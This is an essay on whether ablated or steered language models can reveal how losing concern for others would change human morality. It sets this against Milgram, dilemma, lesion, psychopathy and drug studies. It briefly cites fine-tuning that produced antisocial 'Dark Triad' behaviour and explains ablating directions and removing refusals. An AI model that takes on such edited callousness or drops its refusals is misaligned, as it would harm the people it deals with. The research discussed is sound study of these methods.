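# What ablated language models can and cannot reveal about human moral psychology

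## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Moral psychology studies how people judge right and wrong, and how those judgments affect what they do. Most of its experiments ask people questions or put them in mild situations that end when they leave the laboratory. Some of its questions would require more drastic experiments. The direct test of how far ordinary decency depends on concern for others would be to lastingly remove that concern from a group of healthy adults, leave the rest of their minds alone, and record how they then treated friends, strangers and anyone who stood in their way. No research ethics board would allow it.

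*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of how language models perform on standard empathy tests, separates cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. The forbidden experiment would remove something close to affective empathy and keep cognitive empathy, so its subjects would still know when they were hurting someone.

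The proposal is to run this experiment on a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. After training, it can answer questions and play roles. A value-edited model is one that researchers have altered internally so that its moral answers change. Researchers would give the same dilemmas to the edited and unedited models and treat any difference in their answers as evidence of what a similar loss would do to a person. This design has an advantage over any study of people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that researchers can copy a trained model exactly, so the two models differ only in the intervention.

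For the result to bear on people, and for the study to be an acceptable way of getting it, five things have to be true:

1. Unedited models answer moral questions much as people do.
2. An edit changes one moral capacity and little else.
3. That change corresponds to a change that can occur in people.
4. The edited model's behaviour therefore predicts what people so changed would do.
5. Running the study wrongs no one.

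The prediction about people depends on the three claims listed before it, but the ethical claim does not. A study of this kind could well be worthless even if it harms no one.

### How a language model computes an answer

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, write this as p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of word i given the words before it. To produce a reply, the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two identical copies can therefore answer the same question differently, so any comparison has to use many replies.

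For moral questions, a model's probabilities are often a cleaner measure than the words it produces. Suppose a text ends "Pushing the man off the bridge was", and the researcher counts only two continuations, "wrong" and "acceptable". If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their sum is Z = 0.8. Dividing each probability by Z gives a judgment of 0.75 for "wrong" and 0.25 for "acceptable". Aher and colleagues call Z the validity rate, and they reword their prompts until it is close to 1 before they look at any results. A low Z means that most of the probability went to other continuations.

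A language model turns text into probabilities through many layers of computation. At each layer, it holds a hidden state for each word, a list of usually thousands of numbers that the next layer uses to compute its own. The weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine how each layer does this. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the hidden states are computed anew for each text. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a reply depends only on the weights, the input text and the random draw, unless an experimenter intervenes on the model's internal activity.

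This rules out the easiest version of the experiment, which is to instruct a model to answer as a person who cares for nobody. The instruction changes only the text, and the callousness is gone in a new conversation. This is closer to asking a volunteer to play a villain than to removing anyone's concern for others.

A deeper change needs a target. A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and some properties of a text correspond to directions in that space. For example, texts about acts that people approve of might lie further along one direction than texts about acts that people condemn. Researchers usually compute a direction from texts that describe or display the property they are looking for. They need to test whether the direction picks out that property alone.

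### Four kinds of edit

Ablation removes or zeroes something inside the model to see what changes. The target can be a whole component. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), a study of language disorders, zeroed seven kinds of weight matrix, layer by layer and at five levels of severity, in models from three families, and collected 112,426 scored records of the damage. The target can also be a single direction, and then the arithmetic is short. For a hidden state h and a direction r of length one, the ablated state is

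h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h·r is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. It measures how far h extends along r. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the part to subtract is (3, 0), and subtracting it from h leaves (0, 4).

If r stood for moral approval, a second text with the strongly disapproving state (−5, 4) would also end up at (0, 4). The later layers could then no longer distinguish the two texts by their states at that point. The second coordinate remains 4 in both cases, which illustrates the ideal of specificity, where an edit changes only the intended capacity. In a real model, the same direction may also encode other properties, such as how formal or gloomy a text is, and the subtraction removes those too.

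Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving h' = h + ar for some chosen number a. With a = −2, the two states above become (1, 4) and (−7, 4). Both have moved toward disapproval, but the gap between them is unchanged. Steering therefore shifts the model's answers while keeping the distinction that ablation erases. This matters for the forbidden experiment because a person who lacks concern for others is indifferent to their pain, which is different from wanting them to suffer. A researcher who steers a model toward cruelty to study indifference may end up studying sadism instead.

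In activation replacement, a researcher records the hidden states that a model computes on one text, such as "He lent her his coat", and uses them to replace the states it computes on another, such as "He stole her coat". If the model's verdict on the second text changes to match its verdict on the first, the replaced states carry information that the verdict depends on.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used it to make models choose responses like those of depressed or paranoid people. For each disorder, they generated 1,000 examples based on everyday situations, each with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. They then trained two open models to output the number of an unhealthy response with no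 explanation. Afterwards, the models also completed open-ended sentences in a more negative or more threat-focused way, although they had not been trained on that task. The effects differed between the two disorders, which Milano and Marocco describe as partial specificity.

Their technique keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the rank they used (16) means training 128,000 numbers, against 16 million in W. The change is small only in how many numbers are trained. In ablation, the researcher chooses what to remove and then observes the behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from a chosen behaviour and lets the training procedure determine which weights change, so there is no guarantee that the new behaviour comes from the loss of any one capacity.

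### Refusals and moral judgments

Developers commonly train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals are easy to confuse with moral judgments. A moral judgment is an answer, such as that poisoning a rival is wrong or that lying to a thief is permissible, while a refusal is a reply that declines to answer. Removing a model's refusals does not generally remove its values. The model may still answer a question about cruelty by saying that cruelty is wrong.

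Mistaking a change in how often a model refuses for a change in its moral judgments can produce a false result. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dilemmas and approves the harmful act in 12 of the 60 it answers. After an edit, it answers all 100 and approves the harmful act in 20. Its approval rate has risen from 12 to 20 per cent of all dilemmas, but it is 20 per cent of answered dilemmas both before and after the edit, so the model's judgments may not have changed at all. Schulz and Scheuber list counting refusals in a score among the rival explanations that a study must rule out. They ask researchers to report the refusal rate for each condition and recompute the difference using only the replies that engage with the question. Even this recalculation is reliable only if the refused dilemmas resemble the answered ones, and they may not, since a model is likely to refuse the most disturbing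 ones.

Milano and Marocco avoid the problem on their questionnaires by reading the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, so refusals cannot appear. The drawback, which the validity rate measures, is that if a model would nearly always have refused, the forced choice compares two answers it would hardly ever have given.

### Where the premises come from

No author seems to have stated the whole proposal. Its parts come from several fields, and people who accept one part often doubt the others or don't discuss them.

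One part of the proposal is the idea of simulating experiments that would be costly or harmful to run on people. Aher and colleagues suggest that simulations could help to form and test hypotheses where legal, moral or privacy considerations prevent human studies. Their example is research on what to say to a suicidal person, where a wrong guess can be fatal. Qu, in *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, an MIT student prize essay about economics, recommends models only for preliminary trials and for experiments that would be infeasible with people. On moral judgment in particular, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, report close agreement between one model's ratings and people's, but they call the finding an anecdote and accept models as a proxy only in some circumstances. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*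 (2025) rejects the idea outright. All of this work concerns unedited models whose answers take the place of a human sample, an arrangement researchers call a silicon sample.

Removing concern for others in particular poses a further difficulty. *Heartificial Intelligence* found that the models it tested did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy. If a model has little of this capacity to begin with, an edit can remove less of it, and a small change in the model's answers would be weak evidence of how losing it would affect a person.

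The idea of damaging a model to learn about minds comes from the study of language. Around 2000, psychologists were removing parts of small neural networks to reproduce naming errors and grammatical impairments. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) continues this work with modern models. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko explains the motive in a statement printed in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). Biologists learn about human organs from mice and flies, but no animal has human language, so language researchers had no model organism. Language models are now a candidate. She proposes to "lesion" their critical circuits and compare the results with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury.

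*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that if damage to one component of a model produces the same errors as damage to a particular brain region, that is some evidence that the two carry out related computations, and that if the errors resemble no human deficit, the component does not process language as brains do. The argument depends on having 150 years of clinical records to check the model against. Applying it to morality requires records that could serve the same purpose.

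Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) come closest to the whole proposal, in a few paragraphs of a long survey of brain science and AI. People with dementia are hard to recruit, and their impaired decision-making makes research on them ethically risky. Shankar and colleagues therefore suggest masking networks inside a language model to make an "LLM with Dementia", on which researchers could first try interventions such as speech therapy. They also sketch a model of trauma and a model with anxiety, the latter of which they describe as an ethically safe setting for testing treatments.

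Their proposal concerns illness, however, not morality. It has an advantage over the forbidden experiment because researchers could check whether the damaged model resembles real patients with dementia, whereas there are no healthy adults whose concern for others an experimenter has removed. Still, the measure Shankar and colleagues propose is weak. They would use how consistently the model follows instructions as a proxy for cognitive function, and almost any damage might lower that consistency.

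Opinion divides most on whether an edited model corresponds to a changed person. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, claim that models contain structures of the kind that one theory says underlie mental disorder, and that these structures have effects inside the models. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning produced behaviour mirroring human antisocial profiles, although its purpose was to study risks from AI. A team at Dresden led by the psychologist Magdalena Wekenborg used written prompts to induce states such as anxiety and sadness in six models. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) presents this work as an addition to studies of people and does not claim that models have real emotions.

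Schulz and Scheuber answer that a model trained on a large part of everything people have published has been trained on text showing how frightened people fill in questionnaires, and can reproduce the pattern without anything in it that works like fear. Of the 43 studies they audited, none of those on text-trained models ran a test that ruled out this explanation. They allow that internal edits can address it better than prompts can, because if the edited and unedited copies are given identical text, the text cannot explain why their answers differ. But a steering direction computed from writing about callous people may only make the model imitate the stock callous character in that writing, in which case the result would be evidence about how authors imagine such people.

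Agreement between unedited models and people does not show that the two would respond alike to losing a component. *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (Nautilus, 2026) offers a useful comparison: a digital clock predicts the hands of an analog clock at every hour of the day, though the two have almost nothing in common inside. To extend the comparison, even a perfect match gives no idea of what the analog clock will do when somebody takes out the mainspring. The proposal depends on that kind of prediction. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) distinguishes between using models to play human roles and using them to model cognitive processes. The proposal needs a model of the process, but its evidence tends to come from role-playing.

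Hardly anyone, then, defends the prediction itself for moral edits. Even if the correspondence were perfect, answers to dilemmas would be an imperfect guide to conduct because, as Aher and colleagues observe, people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions.

The premise that authors most often state flatly is that such studies wrong no one. In *I strongly feel that this is an insult to life itself*, Munger quotes and objects to the economist John Horton's claim that his simulated experiments raise no ethical concerns about human subjects. Aher and colleagues knew of no law or ethics-board policy against mistreating simulated agents, but they add that some simulations should perhaps never be run, even accurate ones. In *When No One Gets Hurt*, a commentary on simulated psychology, Pass worries about researchers growing used to staging cruelty and about what others might do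 with the findings. For *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study that steers and ablates representations of pain, the researchers were unsure whether the models themselves could be wronged, so they committed to using the weakest steering that gave a measurable response where they could, and to avoiding needless repetition.

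## How human morality is studied within ethical limits

In the United States, the reasons no ethics board would allow the forbidden experiment go back to *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes. The commission was responding to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to observe the untreated disease. It based its guidance on respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good), and justice in choosing who bears the burdens of research.

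Respect for persons requires informed consent. Subjects must receive the relevant information, understand it, agree without coercion or undue influence, and be free to withdraw at any time. The forbidden experiment cannot meet the last requirement, because leaving the study would not restore a volunteer's concern for others, and someone who had lost that concern might see no reason to want it back.

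Beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits. The commission ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment whatever the benefit. Where a study risks serious impairment, it asked boards to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, the subject's evident willingness. A volunteer's willingness to be made callous might not be enough, because the commission also counted risks to families and to society, and the people the volunteer later met would not have consented. The commission also wanted boards to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. This gives some support to using edited models instead, but only if a model can answer the study's question.

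Federal regulations known as the Common Rule turn these principles into conditions for approval. East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Human Research* (2021) and the online federal code's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (eCFR) both begin by requiring that researchers minimise risks and that any remaining risks be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Boards are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, including possible misuse of the results. According to Health Information & the Law, the Common Rule applies to research conducted or supported by a federal agency that has adopted it, so a study that a company pays for itself may not be covered.

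The commission restricted deception but did not ban it. Researchers may withhold part of the truth only if the study cannot work otherwise, any undisclosed risks to subjects are minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief them. They must answer direct questions truthfully. These limits matter greatly in moral psychology, because a person who knows that the victim is an actor is not deciding whether to hurt anyone. The rules therefore exclude lasting damage to a healthy person's character and leave little room for experiments in which people believe they are doing serious harm.

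### Milgram's experiment and its permitted versions

The best-known experiment of that kind, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), predates the rules. Forty men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University for what they believed was a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and made an accomplice, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, the "learner". The learner sat bound to a chair in the next room, while the teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The teacher had to press the next switch up after every wrong answer. No current reached the learner, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock, and few doubted that the machine worked.

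At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four fixed prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." All 40 men went as far as 300 volts. Five stopped there, four stopped after one more shock, and five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. The other 26, or 65 per cent, continued to the highest voltage.

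Before running his obedience experiment, Milgram described it to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average they predicted that 1.2 per cent would reach 450 volts, and the highest guess was 3 per cent. These predictions were far too low, which is a strong reason to run experiments as well as asking people what they expect.

The participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen laughed nervously, three of them in uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that the session had to stop. Milgram did explain the deception afterwards and arranged a friendly meeting with the learner, as a modern ethics board would want. But the undisclosed risk was plainly more than minimal, and telling participants they had no choice is hard to reconcile with a right to withdraw.

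Milgram later ran many variants. Scientific American reports that full obedience fell to 40 per cent when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner and watched him receive the shocks. In a pilot study where the learner gave no sign of distress, almost every teacher went to 450 volts.

Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, wrote that ethics boards had discouraged or prevented others from repeating the Milgram obedience experiments, and that Jerry Burger's study of the same year was the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* explains that Burger based his solution on Milgram's data, in which 79 per cent of the people who went past 150 volts continued to the highest voltage. In the variant Burger copied, the learner first demands to be let out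 at 150 volts, so Burger ended every session there. In his main condition, 70 per cent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

If the old figure of 79 per cent still holds, about 55 per cent of Burger's participants (0.70 × 0.79) would have reached 450 volts. Nobody can check this without running the part of the experiment that Burger left out. Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues replicated the experiment outside the United States in 2015 and found more obedience than Milgram had, though with weaker shocks. Burger could at least extrapolate from Milgram's complete experiment, but a researcher who wants to remove concern for others has no such records.

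Another solution is to drop the deception. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had 34 participants give up to 20 shocks to a woman they knew was a computer animation. Twenty-three saw and heard her as she protested more and more, until her head slumped forward. The other 11 met her for a few seconds and then received her answers as text, with no protests. The university's ethics committee approved the design.

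All 11 people in the text group gave every shock. Of the 23 who saw and heard the woman, 17 gave every shock and six stopped early, three of them only at the last shock. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The 23 also had higher skin conductance, a measure of arousal. When the woman stared silently near the end, they waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. These figures slightly understate the reluctance because Slater and colleagues excluded one person who had quit after five shocks. It is unclear whether seeing the woman or hearing her protest made the difference, because participants did either both or neither.

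Virtual reality studies like this one are permissible partly because participants always know that nobody is suffering, though one woman said she had to keep reminding herself of it. Slater and colleagues concede that the original ethical problem would return if virtual reality became so convincing that people could not tell it from reality.

Psychologists also disagree about what this kind of obedience consists of. On the traditional account, people enter an "agentic state" in which they attend to the authority and stop noticing the victim. The 2006 study gave some reason to doubt this, since two participants admitted stressing the correct answers as they read them aloud, to help the woman. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) took 40 people through a later virtual version to examine the account more directly.

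*Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) restored the full range of shocks by using 14 professional actors, who had developed characters with a director but did not know what the scene would contain. The experiment had five versions, with an average of fewer than three actors in each. It is also unclear whether the decisions recorded were the actors' or their characters', and a similar question arises when a language model plays a part.

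### Dilemmas that set harm against benefit

All of these experiments change the situation rather than the person. To study a changed moral capacity, researchers usually compare how groups of people respond to the same short stories. Most of the stories are sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. In the standard pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the impersonal version, the respondent can pull a switch that diverts the train toward one person, and in the personal version, the respondent can stop it by pushing someone off a bridge. People approve of pushing the person much less often than of pulling the switch.

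Psychologists call approval of such a sacrifice the utilitarian answer, after the moral theory that judges acts by their total consequences. The label applies whatever the person's reason for giving that answer. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes two ways of reaching it. A person may feel the horror of killing and overrule it, or may not feel much horror. Bartels and Pizarro (2011) found that people who approved more sacrifices scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and a sense that life is meaningless, which is not the profile one would expect of people motivated by the general good.

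Researchers can distinguish between two reasons for approving of harm by presenting both incongruent and congruent dilemmas. In an incongruent dilemma, such as the footbridge case, the duty not to harm conflicts with the balance of consequences. In a congruent dilemma, both count against the harm, as when a parent considers abandoning a baby because it is a burden. Someone who approves of harm only in incongruent dilemmas is responding to the lives saved, while someone who approves of it in both kinds seems to have little aversion to harm.

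A calculation called process dissociation puts numbers on this. Let U be the probability that a person decides by consequences. If he does not, let D be the probability that he decides by the duty not to harm, and assume that otherwise he accepts the harm. He will then reject the harmful act with these probabilities:

congruent: U + (1 − U)D

incongruent: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives U, and D follows. Suppose Ann rejects the harm in 95 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 20 per cent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and her D is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. Bob rejects the harm in 40 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 20 per cent of incongruent ones, so his U is 0.20 and his D is 0.25. On sacrificial dilemmas alone they look identical, because both endorse the harm in 80 per cent of cases, even though Ann cares a great deal about both duty and consequences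 and Bob cares little about either.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, which adds a third quantity, a general preference for doing nothing. In most sacrificial dilemmas the harm requires an action, so a person who dislikes acting gives the same answers as a person with strict principles. A researcher who edits a language model faces the same ambiguities, and a higher approval rate in the footbridge dilemma would not show that the edit had removed concern for the victim.

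### Patients who have lost social emotions

Researchers cannot ethically damage a person's brain to see how their moral judgement changes, so the closest they can get is to study people who already have brain damage. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the midline, is necessary for normal social emotions such as compassion and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to both sides of this region, four after a burst aneurysm and two after surgery for a tumour. All six were adults when the damage occurred. Their intelligence was generally intact, and they still knew the ordinary social and moral rules. A clinician who did not know the hypotheses rated five as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as somewhat less impaired.

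The patients read 50 scenarios, 18 non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal, and answered yes or no to questions such as "Would you … in order to …?" Twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people did the same. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by how much the comparison groups agreed. On eight low-conflict scenarios, such as abandoning an unwanted baby, every patient rejected the harm, as did nearly everybody else. On the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save several people, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage.

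The patients resembled Ann more than Bob. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on explicit rules, one against harming people and one for saving as many as possible. The patients answered normally when both rules gave the same answer, but when the rules conflicted, they no longer had the emotional reaction that leads most people to refuse.

Other groups fit this account. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies in which people with frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia, who also tend to lack empathy, approved more personal sacrifices. But calculation alone doesn't explain how patients with this damage play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The patients reject unfair offers unusually often, which costs both players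 money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger when the patients are themselves provoked. If so, the same injury dulls some emotions and also weakens control over anger, so it can't be treated as the loss of a single capacity.

The dilemmas engage more than emotion. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients approved fewer sacrifices than other people and showed more emotional arousal while deciding.

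The study also had only six patients, and their difference from healthy people on the high-conflict scenarios barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, reports that Antonio Damasio and the rest of the team warned against using the findings to predict how people would act in real situations.

### Offenders who seem not to care

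Researchers can also compare these patients with psychopaths, who are callous without any known brain injury. Clinicians assess psychopathy from an interview and case records, using a 20-item checklist with a maximum score of 40. If weak emotion were enough to make people approve of sacrifice, psychopaths should answer as the brain-injured patients did.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested this with 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 healthy men. During a stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. However, the three groups' answers did not differ significantly on 21 dilemmas drawn from the same set as the patients', and all three approved of impersonal harm more than personal harm. Cima and colleagues concluded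 that psychopaths understand right and wrong and lack only the motivation to act on it.

That conclusion goes further than the data. With 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, their average approval was higher than that of the comparison groups. Participants also answered the question "Would you do it?", which doesn't directly measure whether they knew the act was wrong.

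Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012), in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, argued that the null result came from mixing two kinds of psychopath, one with an inborn lack of emotion and little anxiety, the other highly anxious. They tested 24 psychopathic inmates of a Wisconsin prison, 12 of each kind, and 24 non-psychopathic inmates. Their cut-off on the checklist was 30, while Cima and colleagues had used 26. The low-anxious psychopaths approved 58 per cent of personal harms, and the non-psychopaths approved 46 per cent. The high-anxious psychopaths approved 49 per cent, which was not significantly different from the non-psychopaths. Both kinds of psychopath approved more of the impersonal acts, such as lying on a tax return, than the non-psychopaths did.

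The evidence for two kinds of psychopathy is weaker than it looks. The two psychopathic groups differed significantly from each other only when the researchers compared the least anxious third with the most anxious third, eight men each. The statistic they report for that comparison matches a calculation that treats eight men's answers to ten dilemmas as 80 independent observations. Answers from the same man tend to be correlated, so such a calculation overstates the evidence.

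Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) judged that direct studies had failed to show a consistent deficit in psychopaths' explicit moral judgment. The wording of the questions may explain part of the confusion. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that these traits affect what people would do but not what they judge right. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. Psychopathic traits were related to the answers to both questions. Researchers would also need to ask an edited model both what it would do and what is right, because a model that identified an act as wrong and chose it anyway would be a quite different result from a model that could no longer identify it as wrong.

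### Changing healthy people for a few hours

A drug can temporarily change a healthy person's moral judgments. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single high dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of the brain chemical serotonin. According to Bownds's (2010) summary, *Serotonin regulates our moral judgements*, the volunteers became less willing to endorse harming someone directly, such as by pushing a person in front of a train, and rejected fewer unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. On both tasks, the drug moved healthy people's responses in the opposite direction from those of the patients with prefrontal damage. The effect was stronger in people who already had high empathy.

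Ethicists have debated whether this is an improvement. John Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, would have done so if he had been more averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence concerned imaginary dilemmas with innocent victims, so it reveals little about fighting off an attacker.

A more pressing question for psychology is whether citalopram increases concern for other people or just makes people more averse to any kind of harm. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested this with real decisions in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. People could earn money by letting either themselves or a stranger receive painful but safe electric shocks. Most people need more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made them more reluctant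 in both cases, which suggests that it increases aversion to harm in general. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, reduced altruism, as *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* also notes. An ethics board can therefore approve a study that slightly reduces people's concern for others, provided that the effect wears off by the next day.

### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Crockett's later experiment is unusual because somebody could really get hurt. Almost everything else known about changed moral capacities comes from answers to imaginary dilemmas, and there is direct evidence that such answers poorly predict what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed people five mice that were apparently about to receive an electric shock. Participants could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants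 did not know that.

People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely not to press the button as people who stood in front of the cages. People's answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas did not predict whether they would press it, though the answers were related to how they thought and felt about the decision. Mice are a mild substitute for human victims, and the gap between imagined and real choices may be larger or smaller in other situations. Still, the result is consistent with Milgram's finding that his students failed to predict what ordinary men would do.

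A language model that only produces text can only answer hypothetically, like the people who imagined the mice. Even if its answers matched people's on every dilemma, any gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do would remain, and editing the model could not close it.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies shows whether a decent adult who suddenly lost all concern for others would start to cheat her colleagues, or whether habit, reputation and her knowledge of the rules would keep her behaviour much the same. The six patients come closest to this case, but their injuries also affected their tempers, and Koenigs and colleagues had no moral judgments from before the damage to compare with. The psychopathic offenders differ from other people in many ways besides their lack of concern, including a criminal record, and nobody knows what they would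 have been like if they had cared about others. The drug studies compare healthy people in altered and unaltered states, but the changes are small and end within hours, too soon to affect a friendship or a career.

Human studies lack a comparison of the same mind before and after a single lasting loss. Researchers hope to get that comparison from an edited model and its unedited copy. Whether the result applies to the forty-year-old woman depends first on how closely the unedited model's answers resemble hers.

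## How closely unedited models match people's moral judgments

To get a language model to answer like a forty-year-old woman, a researcher has to describe her in the prompt, including her age, sex and perhaps her schooling and religion, before asking the question. Repeating this with many descriptions, in the same proportions as a real population, produces a "silicon sample".

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023), with political surveys in mind. They turned the records of real American survey respondents into short first-person backstories, gave these to GPT-3, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relations among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in the corresponding human groups. This standard is demanding because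 a model that matched the national average but gave every group the same opinions would fail it.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, applied the method to a moral case, using five models to simulate respondents. In their scenario, taken from an earlier study of people, a physician bills a health insurer for services never provided. To match the human sample in one version, they drew ages at random around a mean of about 34 and made 77.6 per cent of the simulated respondents female and 30.4 per cent students. Each simulated respondent rated 12 possible motives and 16 character traits on a six-point scale, in a freshly shuffled order, and returned only numbers.

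Two details of the procedure affect how far to trust such a sample. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which reuses these ratings, reports that the researchers discarded any reply their software could not read and continued until they had 200 respondents in each condition. A complete set of 200 therefore does not show how many replies failed or whether the failures had something in common. The simulated samples also copied the ages of the human samples. The people who read the other version of the scenario were about 49 on average, so a difference between the two versions could come from the wording or from age. Wu and Dreher could adjust for age among their simulated respondents, but not in the original comparison between people.

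### What a correlation of .95 leaves open

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported the best-known favourable result in 2023 and called it an anecdote. They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated, using prompts that didn't describe any particular respondent. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at .95.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, not whether the numbers themselves match. Suppose people and a model rate four acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and each act has two versions, one affecting a stranger and one affecting a relative. The ratings below are invented.

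| Act | People, stranger | People, relative | Model, stranger | Model, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | −3 | −3.5 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Across the eight pairs of ratings, the correlation is about .95. It is this high because the four acts differ from one another far more than the two versions of any one act do. But changing the stranger to a relative raises people's ratings by one point and lowers the model's by half a point, so anyone who used this model to study how kinship affects moral judgment would get the direction wrong. The model's ratings are also three-quarters of a point too low on average, which does not affect the correlation.

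Averages also hide disagreement. If half the people rate an act at 3 and the other half at −1, the average is 1, a rating nobody gave. A model that always answers 1 still matches that average perfectly.

The forbidden experiment tests for a difference between two conditions, where the variable is the edit rather than kinship. Even if the unedited model's ratings correlated perfectly with people's, we wouldn't know how either would change between those conditions.

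Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that the correlation, though impressive, does not show that models can replace participants to any interesting degree. The study they were answering had proposed using models to generate hypotheses, try out test questions and corroborate data from people. Generating hypotheses involves no participants, and corroborating human data requires that someone has already collected it. On trying out questions, Harding and colleagues argued that models process text too well to have trouble where human readers would.

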